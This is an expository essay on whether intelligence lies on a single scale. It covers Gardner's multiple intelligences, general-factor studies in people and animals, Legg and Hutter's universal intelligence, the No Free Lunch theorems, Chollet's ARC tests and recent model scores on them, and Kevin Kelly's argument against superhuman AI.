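- Some people, such as savants and prodigies, have an exceptional amount of it compared with their other abilities.
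- It has identifiable core operations, such as sensitivity to pitch in music.
- It develops along its own path, from novice to expert.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Experiments support its separateness, for example by showing that two tasks don't interfere with each other.
- Results from mental tests support it.
- People can express it in symbols, such as writing, musical notation or maps.

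Gardner never required a candidate to meet every criterion, and he set no passing score, so another psychologist could apply the list and get a different number of intelligences. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) accept some of this looseness. They argue that a small number of intelligences is more useful than either a single all-purpose intelligence or a vast collection of tiny mental modules, but they don't present the eight as the definitive description of the mind.

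Evidence from brain damage is the strongest part of the case, and it has improved. Gardner (2026), in *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence*, cites work by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues on two people with severe aphasia, who could neither produce nor understand ordinary language. They could still work out which pattern completed a grid of shapes and what rule turned one set of digits into another. In brain scans of healthy people, the language system was not active during logical reasoning.

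This is good evidence that language and logic use different mechanisms, but it covers only one of the 28 possible pairs among eight intelligences. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* argues that neuroscience since the 1980s has not found a brain divided into modules for particular forms of cognition. Gardner and Moran describe each intelligence as a composite of many finer processes, so the theory doesn't require one brain region per intelligence. The composites must still be fairly distinct, though, and a finding about language alone can't establish that for the other six.

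Abilities that rely on separate mechanisms can also have correlated scores. An injury can disable a person's leg without weakening the arms, yet people with strong legs tend to have strong arms. Language and logic could likewise depend on different parts of the brain and still correlate across the population, because of shared genes, health or schooling, or because each helps the other develop.

### Testing the eight intelligences

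Beth Visser tested those correlations directly in a thesis, and published the study as *Beyond g* in 2006 with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. She gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general cognitive ability. Most of the domains included nonverbal tests. If the intelligences were independent, a person's score in one domain should be a poor predictor of their score in another.

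Instead, the tests mostly correlated positively, and factor analysis produced a large general factor. Every purely cognitive test correlated significantly with the separate test of general ability, but the musical and bodily-kinaesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not. The two tests with the highest loadings on the general factor were a test of mathematical reasoning and a test of sorting things into categories, which Visser had included as a measure of naturalist intelligence.

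The result counts heavily against eight independent intelligences. It fits the hierarchy much better, and the exceptions are abilities that the hierarchy barely covers or leaves out. Whether those exceptions help Gardner depends partly on which abilities we call intelligences. Many psychologists would call musical or athletic ability a talent. Gardner could reply that calling mathematics an intelligence and music a talent just repeats the preferences of people who write IQ tests.

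His published answers to critics make three main points, the first about method. In reply to a critique by Lynn Waterhouse, Gardner and Moran ask for "intelligence-fair" tests, which assess an ability in its natural setting, for example bodily intelligence through movement and interpersonal intelligence through social interaction. A written test of social skill may mostly measure reading, which would create correlations unrelated to social skill. That is a real danger, but Visser's nonverbal tests reduce it, and it can't explain why spatial and mathematical tests correlate. In Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *The "Science" of Human Intelligence*, Gardner grants that linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial intelligence lend themselves to short-answer tests.

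Their second point is that correlations might show how intelligences interact. Some people have what Gardner calls a "searchlight" profile, with intelligences of similar strength, and others have a "laser" profile, in which one or two dominate. But if many people had searchlight profiles, some high on everything and some low on everything, the result would be a general factor, so the reply redescribes *g* without removing it.

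Finally, they present the theory as a synthesis of findings from many fields, which no single experiment can test. They compare it to evolution and plate tectonics, theories that gained support as evidence accumulated. The comparison is partly fair, but accumulating evidence can also count against a theory. Gardner's own criteria for an intelligence included results from mental tests. His claim that the intelligences are "relatively independent" may be compatible with moderate correlations between them, but he has never said how large a correlation would refute it.

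In Project Spectrum in the 1980s, Gardner and his colleagues developed assessments of the kind he wanted and found distinctive profiles in children as young as 3 or 4. The hierarchy also predicts distinctive profiles, since two children with the same *g* can differ in every broad ability. To distinguish the theories, researchers would have to show that correlations between the domains largely disappear when the tests are fair.

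Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory of 1985 proposes three intelligences: analytical, creative and practical. He argued that conventional tests mainly measure analytical intelligence. Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences* describes the measures Sternberg and his collaborators developed for the other two, such as writing a caption for a cartoon. The case for these measures depends on whether they predict success that analytical tests fail to predict. Even if they do, they could still correlate with *g*, so good predictions would not show that the three intelligences are independent.

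### Other species

Opponents of a single scale, including the writer Kevin Kelly, often point to animals with one outstanding ability. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and recovers many of them from memory months later. Grey squirrels can find their own buried nuts even when other squirrels have buried nuts nearby. In laboratory experiments, nutcrackers have outperformed related jays at remembering places but not colours. Their advantage therefore looks like an adaptation for storing food rather than a better memory in general.

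Within a species, however, abilities can be correlated. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes a study by Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003), who tested 56 genetically varied mice on five learning tasks. The mice had to associate a signal with a shock, stay still to avoid an unpleasant place, find their way back by keeping track of their own movements, tell odours apart and navigate by landmarks. The tasks made different demands on the senses and on movement, so a mouse with poor eyesight would not have been at a disadvantage in all of them. Mice that did well on one task still tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 38 percent of the variation in performance.

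That is a modest figure. With five completely unrelated tasks, a first principal component would still explain 20 percent of the variance, and it would explain 38 percent if every pair of tasks correlated at a little over 0.2. But *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that repeated experiments with the mouse battery gave similar figures, from 38 to 43 percent, and that performance on it also correlated with working memory. Most bird species tested so far have given similar results. Song sparrows are an exception, with two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first. Unreliable measurements may explain this.

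Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the animal research and concluded that it was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor reflected general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, objected that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and that one can't infer from it how cognition works or evolved. The factor may also have different causes in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on learning by association, while people are more likely to look for rules.

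Even if every species had a general factor with the same cause, these factors wouldn't put the species on one scale. Take three birds from each of two imaginary species, and score them from 0 to 10:

| Bird | Memory for places | Memory for colours |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, first bird | 7 | 2 |
| Species A, second bird | 8 | 3 |
| Species A, third bird | 9 | 4 |
| Species B, first bird | 2 | 7 |
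| Species B, second bird | 3 | 8 |
| Species B, third bird | 4 | 9 |

Within each species, the two kinds of memory correlate perfectly, so one factor ranks the three birds the same way however the two kinds are weighted. Across all six birds, the correlation is −0.81. Species A is better at remembering places and species B at remembering colours, so which species has the better memory overall depends on the weights.

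*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes differences within a population, so it doesn't measure how general any individual is. Giving two populations the same tests doesn't help if the testers calculate ability scores relative to one population and apply them to the other. This is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the inference from a language model's above-average IQ score to human-level general intelligence. In people, doing well on IQ test puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but that correlation holds "in one species", and applying it to a machine requires separate evidence that the same abilities go together there.

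A scale between species is still possible, but to establish one, researchers would have to give many species the same tasks and find that those which do better on one generally do better on the rest. They would also have to make the tasks equally fair to animals with different senses, bodies and motives, which is much harder than comparing one mouse with another. Some comparisons among primates do suggest consistent differences, and Burkart and colleagues take them seriously. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, list the ranking of species by cognitive ability among their concerns about the review. Primates are also close relatives with similar senses and hands, so a ranking that worked for them might not extend to birds such as nutcrackers.

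## Definitions meant to cover any machine: Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and the No Free Lunch theorems (1997 to 2019)

An IQ score compares a person with a population. A score like that would mean little for a machine, because machines differ from each other even more than animals do, and some outperform others by many orders of magnitude. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for an absolute measure instead. They condensed about 70 existing definitions into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed that phrase as a formula.

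In their framework, an agent acts and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. A tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, so the rewards define the goal, as food does in experiments with animals. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what it has observed so far.
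- *μ* is one environment, such as a game of chess, including its rule for giving rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward is at most 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so one has to choose a reference machine.
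- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A long series of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the series can reproduce it.

The weights favour simple environments partly because one can't give infinitely many environments equal weight. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments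 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Universal intelligence ranks Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation. This is because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in many simple ones. The program scores higher if it also remembers its previous action, since it can then learn to alternate between two actions in environments that reward only alternation. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would rank, but they suspected that the human brain, which is specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

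Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to randomness, which statisticians can define and test for even though they can't check a sequence for every possible pattern. Similarly, a tester could estimate an agent's score from its results in randomly generated environments. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem.

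### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose that agent A earns the full reward in environment 1 and nothing anywhere else, while agent B does so only in environment 2. On one reference machine the environments have complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and on another machine these are swapped:

| Reference machine | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | A's score | B's score |
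|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2⁻³ = 1/8 | 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Second | 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 | 2⁻³ = 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

A is four times as intelligent as B on the first machine and a quarter as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. A theorem limits the effect. One machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the length of a translator. But each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a difference of two bits changes the weight by a factor of 4, as in the table, and a difference of 100 bits would change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

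Hutter later helped show how much the choice of weights can matter. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

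These constructions are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind two of them unnatural. But a natural machine is hard to define. One could require short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. A 2010 attempt to avoid that choice, by comparing how easily machines simulate each other, had no mathematical solution.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, once their actions first differ, rewards only the agent that was losing elsewhere. So although some rankings of minds hold under any weights when the list of abilities is short, as with A and C in the earlier table of three minds, none do when the list includes every computable environment.

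### What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

One might try to avoid the choice of weights by treating all problems equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods then tie. In their setting, a problem *f* assigns a value to each of a finite number of points, and there are finitely many possible values. A method examines one new point at a time, and it can use the values it has already found to choose the next. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem as follows. For any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of steps *m*, any way *c* of scoring the results and any score *k*,

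Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *b*))), where both sums run over all possible problems *f*

Here *Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*) is the series of values that method *a* finds in *m* steps, and δ is 1 if the score equals *k* and 0 if it doesn't. Each side therefore counts the problems on which a method scores exactly *k*. The counts are equal for every *k*, so the average scores are equal.

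Take three boxes in a row, each of which is empty (0) or holds a coin (1). A searcher may open two of them and always starts with the first. One method always opens box 2 next. A second method assumes that neighbours are alike, so it opens box 2 after finding a coin and box 3 after finding nothing. A third method does the opposite of the second. The table gives the number of coins each method finds:

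| Contents of the boxes | Fixed order | Neighbours alike | Neighbours differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each method finds no coins in two arrangements, one coin in four and two coins in two. The methods tie because the contents of the first box give no information about the other boxes. For example, of the four arrangements with a coin in box 1, two have a coin in box 2 and two have a coin in box 3.

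If 0 1 0 and 1 0 1 never occur, the method that assumes neighbours are alike finds 7 coins over the remaining six arrangements, the fixed order finds 6 and the opposite method finds 5. Igel and Toussaint show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set contains every rearrangement of each problem in it. With four boxes, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems meet this condition. Any limit on how sharply neighbouring points can differ violates it, so realistic classes of problems rarely qualify.

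Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against concluding too much from this. Regularities in the world help only a method whose assumptions match them, and the third method's assumptions made it worse than the fixed order. Some researchers have tried to refute the theorems by giving simpler problems more weight, as Legg and Hutter do in defining universal intelligence. Wolpert replies that these researchers have only assumed a particular distribution of problems. Universal intelligence can rank agents because its weights are unequal, so its rankings are justified only to the extent that the weights are.

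The No Free Lunch theorems are compatible with a broadly capable learner. They count all possible problems equally, and almost all of those problems have no pattern. For a long row of boxes, fewer than one arrangement of contents in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than a full list of what the boxes hold. In the real world, objects persist and nearby places tend to be alike. A learner that exploits such regularities could beat another on every problem people care about and do worse only on problems that resemble random noise. The theorems do rule out a learner that needs no assumptions. How many practical problems one set of assumptions can serve depends on the world, and mathematics alone can't answer it.

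### Hoel's argument against superintelligence

In July 2017 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel used No Free Lunch to argue against superintelligence, in an essay he has since updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel grants that the theorems don't account for how likely each problem is, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", that adapting a mind to some problems makes it worse at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter in every environment than any creature living there. It would have to survive more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that such an organism can be defined but not built, and that the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors huge numbers and plans world domination. He expects specialists to outcompete any generalist. LeCun and his co-authors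 later drew on No Free Lunch in their case for specialised AI.

This is a good argument against a mind that beats the best specialist at everything, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that it greatly exceed people, who are one of the species in the analogy. A reader who replied to Hoel pointed out that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and people may be a long way below it. Similarly, the speed of light limits how fast machines can move, but they can still move much faster than people. The reader added that software can reconfigure itself for each task, which an animal's body can't do.

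Some of Hoel's evidence is also out of date. In 2017 a network trained for one task usually did badly at another, and Hoel took this as proof of the principle. In his update, he concedes that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI as general as people within his lifetime, though not superintelligence. If the trade-off between breadth and skill doesn't prevent a machine from matching people, Hoel needs a separate reason to think it would keep the machine from going well beyond them.

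### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

Chollet accepts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that every learner needs assumptions, and concludes that AI researchers should not aim for universal intelligence. Human assumptions suit a limited range of tasks. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, find it harder in three, and can hardly do it in four. Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, because it extends far beyond the problems that shaped its evolution but covers a small part of all conceivable problems. A measure of intelligence therefore has to specify a range of tasks, and he chooses those that matter to people.

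Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure. Their formula counts only an agent's results, regardless of how it works inside. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could get close to the top score just by memorising what AIXI would do in its first steps. For Chollet, that score would reflect the work of whoever compiled the list of memorised actions.

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. Chollet's example is a program that stores situations together with good responses and looks up the closest match. With enough examples it could master any video game, though it could barely handle situations unlike the ones it had stored. A strong human chess player must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but the same inference fails for Deep Blue because its programmers gave it much of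 what it needed.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks. The calculation must account for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how far the new situations differ from those it has met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed 10 practice games is more intelligent than the one that needed 10 million. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learners, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns, but it doesn't lower a system's score for prior knowledge.

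Defining intelligence as efficient learning makes it narrower than the everyday idea. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. A doctor who makes good use of 30 years' experience also seems intelligent, however long it took to learn the job.

### The ARC tests

In 2019 Chollet introduced a test based on his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge of things like objects and numbers, which people have from early childhood. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so a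 player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan.

Scores on both tests have risen very quickly:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models at launch | Under 1% |
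| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Chollet and colleagues reported the first figure in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the launch scores for the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores, and its *Results* lists the 95.8 and 100 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Other companies are close behind. *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

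The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had argued for such a setup in August, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the standard one. According to The Decoder, the standard setup discarded that model's reasoning after every action. The standard setup is better for comparing models, since they all get the same interface. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to solve the games under standard conditions.

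Under Chollet's definition, the number of actions a player needs matters more than the score, because it measures how much experience of a game the player needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could complete the games.

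This is strong evidence that machines can learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. In 2019 Chollet compared deep-learning models, the family Astra belongs to, to his lookup program. He allowed that their successors might generalise better, and asked for tests that measured how much experience they needed. On such a test, Astra learned from less experience of each game than the typical person.

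But his definition also counts what a system knew beforehand. Astra had learned from far more text and code than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. Keeping some of the games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but the model can still practise on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable as developers' training data increasingly targeted them. People also bring years of experience to a new game, and whatever evolution has given them. To compare the overall efficiency of people and AI systems, researchers would need to measure the prior knowledge of both on the same scale, and counting actions doesn't do that.

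*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas many human skills, such as running a business or raising a child, have neither.

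## Kevin Kelly against the single scale (2017)

Predictions of superhuman AI often go back to a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

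Good's definition doesn't require a scale, because a machine meets it by surpassing people at every intellectual activity. His argument requires even less, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing AI could still build a better designer, which could build an even better one. But Good assumed that the improvements would stay large. If the first redesign improves a machine by 10 points and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total improvement never reaches 20.

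Bostrom relies more on a scale. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes AI rising from far below a human baseline to parity with it, then to parity with all of humanity combined, and finally to "strong superintelligence". Parity depends on how one weights the different abilities, unlike being better at all of them. Bostrom knew that something can be better than people at one ability without being better at others, and wrote that bats interpret sonar better than people and calculators do arithmetic better. He also wrote that the AI of 2014 was below people "on any reasonable metric", a claim that doesn't depend on which reasonable metric one chooses.

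Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked the whole picture in April 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay that is also on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that most technical people graph intelligence as Bostrom does, on a line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels. It is then easy to imagine the line continuing far beyond us. Kelly identified five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI would arrive soon, and answered each with a claim of his own:

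| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will be general purpose, as human minds are | Human minds are not general purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| Silicon can support human intelligence | Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other materials |
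| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs |

### Many dimensions

Kelly's case against a single scale of intelligence starts with evolution. A disc that branches outward from the earliest life, with all living species around the rim, is a more accurate picture of evolution than the ladder people used to imagine, which led from fish through reptiles and mammals to humans. Each living species has come through three billion years of successful reproduction, so Kelly considers a cockroach as highly evolved as a person. He thinks ranking intelligence on a ladder is the same mistake. He names eight animals, including a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that no scientific evidence puts them in order of intelligence.

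The point about evolution proves little, because cheetahs and tortoises are equally evolved in Kelly's sense and cheetahs still run faster. The list of animals is a better argument, and the research on food-storing birds supports it, but it shows only that some animals can't be ranked against each other. It may be impossible to say whether a dolphin is smarter than an octopus, but nearly everyone would rank a gorilla above a clam. Asking whether a particular machine could be smarter than people requires only one comparison, so the difficulty of ranking eight animals doesn't answer it.

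Kelly argues that a mind combines many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and long-term memory, and that each varies independently. He compares minds to symphonies, which differ in melody and tempo as well as volume. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, but most of its other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly expects us to call AIs smarter when they solve problems that people couldn't, though he thinks "different" would be the right word. The New Atlantis praised the essay for opposing "false reification", which was also Gould's objection to *g*.

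Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (Princeton CITP, 2017). He split Kelly's first answer into two claims, that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He had no firm opinion on the first, and thought the answer might be different for machines and people, but he rejected the inference to the second. His example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting the ball with accuracy and power. Felten wrote that every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better at the job than he is, because each of them beats him at every one of these skills.

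Kelly's own essay contains a similar case. He lists possible minds that people might call superhuman, beginning with one that is like a human mind but answers faster. Such a mind would equal a human mind in every other respect and exceed it in speed, so it would rank higher however one weighted the dimensions. Kelly also describes several other minds on the list by whether they can create a "greater" mind, which makes sense only if some minds are greater than others.

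A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills make up centre field but have no such list for intelligence. This is a fair limit on the analogy, because if many kinds of thinking are still undiscovered, as Kelly believes, nobody can confirm that a machine is better than people at all of them. But a machine could still outperform people at every kind of thinking they now use in science, business and politics, and its weakness in some undiscovered kind would do little to help them compete with it.

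Kelly also points out that we have no accepted metric for deciding whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he expects the same trouble in deciding which of two minds is smarter. This is a good reason to distrust precise scores, but it doesn't rule out rough comparisons. People often make those before they have an instrument, as when they could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice long before anyone built a thermometer.

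### "No one entity will do all we do better"

Kelly's most testable prediction is that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". He supports it with the history of physical machines. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

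This is still true in December 2026, most clearly because AI remains poor at much of what people do with their bodies. In August, in The Technium's *Worldbuilding with Spatial Intelligence*, Kelly wrote that language models had PhD-level knowledge of every subject but often lacked common sense and struggled when given a robot's body. Machines are, however, overtaking people at individual physical skills. Roberts and Portus, of Queensland University of Technology, mention a robot that defeated an elite table tennis player by reacting faster and more consistently than any person could. In *Robot Basketball*, a September post listed on RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, Kelly describes a bet with Craig Mod, who was sure that robots would soon play basketball better than people.

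The prediction is also very easy to satisfy, because any human advantage, however small, keeps it true. If a machine were better than people at 99 of 100 abilities, Kelly would be right that it didn't do everything better, but it might still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a large lead only in "virtually all domains of interest". The industrial comparison has the same weakness, since machines took over most heavy lifting and long-distance transport without any single machine having to beat people at everything.

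Felten's forecast was more specific. If machine intelligence continued to have many dimensions, he expected machines to overtake people one dimension at a time, over a long period in which machines and people were each better at some things. He thought this period had already been going on for years. Since he wrote, machines have learned to write, program and do mathematical research at a high level, while people have kept many of their physical advantages.

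### Trade-offs and general-purpose minds

Kelly's second answer is that human minds are not general purpose. They evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so he places them in a corner of the space of all possible minds. He adds the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design at once. A mind built to do everything would do many jobs adequately but none very well, like a Swiss Army knife, and specialised minds would outperform it.

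The engineering rule holds when resources are fixed. Suppose a designer has 10 units of computing power to divide between two abilities, and each unit adds one point. A specialist can score 10 and 0, while a generalist scores 5 and 5. A generalist with 40 units could score 20 and 20, beating the 10-unit specialist at its own speciality, but it would still lose to a specialist that put all 40 units into one ability. Like Hoel's similar argument, the rule excludes a mind that beats every specialist with equal resources, but it does not exclude a machine that beats people by using far more.

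By Kelly's figures, a human brain runs on about 25 watts, while the largest AI computing centres use gigawatts. One gigawatt would power 40 million brains. With that much power, an AI has less need to limit one ability to support another. It isn't 40 million times as capable, though, because such a centre serves many users at once and silicon may be much less efficient than brain tissue.

A machine can also get around some trade-offs by containing specialists. A general program that sends arithmetic to a calculator and chess positions to a chess engine will do both superbly, and only has to recognise which tool each problem needs. Kelly foresaw such combinations and called them societies of mind, a phrase he borrowed from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. He still expected no single entity to do everything better than people. How strong that claim is depends on whether a society of specialists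 counts as one entity, which matters little to a customer who gives one system a task and gets back a finished result.

The Swiss Army knife is no longer a good description of AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the writer Robin Sloan observed that each landmark system before language models had a particular purpose, such as playing Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). Language models had a purpose too, but their training at great scale gave them a much wider use. Sloan concluded that "generality has been achieved". This is generality in the sense of breadth, whereas Kelly had argued mainly against a mind that was the best at everything. But Kelly had also predicted, without qualification, that none of the new AIs would be general purpose.

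He now describes the leading models differently. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, an October 2026 post on The Technium, he calls them "by default, generalists". In *Slop Style*, posted there in November, he discusses AI agents that turn a technical paper into a music video. To do this well, an agent has to understand the science, compose the music, write rhyming lyrics, plan the dancing and direct the camera. Only a few people could even attempt all five, and Kelly calls it "a job for a superhuman". He thinks the results can be amazing, though he had expected less of general-purpose systems when he compared them to a Swiss Army knife.

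### Whether thought depends on its material

Many people who expect human-level AI rely on the idea of universal computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. If thinking is a calculation of this kind, a computer could in principle reproduce it. Kelly's third answer is that the thesis holds only for a computer with unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A slow copy of a mind is useless when an answer is needed immediately. He infers that two systems can think the same way in real time only if they are made of the same sort of material.

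Kelly goes further and says that very human-like thought would need very human-like tissue. Even the gut has a nervous system that influences decisions, so a faithful copy of human thinking would have to include much of the body. He argues that the closer the artificial tissue came to human tissue, the less reason there would be to build it, because people can already make a human being in nine months.

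Speed matters, but a different material might still be fast enough. Suppose a chip needs a thousand steps to imitate one event in a nerve cell. If it performs its steps a million times as fast as the events occur, the imitation will run a thousand times faster than the original. Real brains have billions of cells working at once, so imitating a whole brain could be prohibitively expensive, and Kelly may be right that nobody will pay for it. But that would depend on particular chips and prices, which change.

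In any case, his third answer counts against artificial humans much more than against superhuman machines. As Felten pointed out, a superintelligence has to outperform us but need not resemble us. Kelly himself sees ways of thinking unlike ours as the main benefit of AI. His example is flight, where engineers succeeded with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. The resulting aircraft fly faster than birds and carry more.

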